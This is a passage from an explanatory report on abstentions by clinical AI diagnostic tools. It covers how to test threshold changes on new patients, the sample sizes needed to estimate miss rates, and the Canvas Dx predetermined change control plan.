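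Better explanations can be worthwhile even if they don't reduce abstention. Suppose the tool still abstains on all 155 patients but correctly names the missing test or the two conflicting letters, and this shortens each review from ten minutes to six. Doctors would save just over ten hours, more than if the tool instead answered 40 of the cases correctly. This depends on the reasons being right, because a doctor who follows a wrong reason may lose more time than a correct one saves.

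### Testing and controlling a change

A hospital should test any change on patients who were not part of the review, because a new question or threshold may fit only the reviewed cases. The team should decide how many errors it will accept before looking at the results. It can then run the old and new versions on these patients' records and separately check the new version's answers in cases where the old one abstained, since a few dozen wrong answers can go unnoticed among hundreds of correct ones.

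The 40 invented cases are too few to show how often the tool misses the disease. If it found the disease in all five patients who had it, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45% (95% confidence limit). To lower that limit to 5%, the tool would have to find the disease in 60 out of 60 patients who had it. If 12.9% of newly answered cases have the disease, that would take about 465 such cases. With 40 of these cases per 1,000 patients, a department that screens 40 patients a day would need more than nine months to collect them. Using stored records with known diagnoses would be quicker, provided that the tool is given only the information available at the time.

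The manufacturer of a regulated device normally controls the model and its thresholds, so the hospital should send its review findings to the manufacturer. The hospital can still improve its own data entry and stop out-of-scope patients from reaching the device.

Regulators can approve some changes in advance. Besides the threshold changes and retraining already described, the Canvas Dx plan, in the copy published by Innolitics, lets Cognoa add new items from its existing questionnaires and videos. Cognoa has to evaluate each change and verify the software. A change outside the plan needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Cognoa did no new clinical testing for the submission that contained the plan.

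The plan describes threshold changes as a way to give more children a definite result while maintaining or improving the share of positive and negative results that are correct. This is a much better target than a lower abstention rate alone, but the number of errors can still grow. In the device's first study, 15 of 78 positive results were wrong. If the device gave twice as many positive results and the same share were correct, 30 would be wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on what would have happened to those children after an indeterminate result.

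None of these studies reviewed abstentions in clinical use, fixed their causes, and then checked the new answers on later patients. Dhaubhadel and colleagues looked for causes but did not go on to fix them and test again. Shi and colleagues changed the evidence, but their models assessed drugs rather than patients. Canvas Dx has come closest, because Cognoa changed its thresholds and published results from later patients. But the mix of children also changed, so the effect of the new thresholds alone is unclear.
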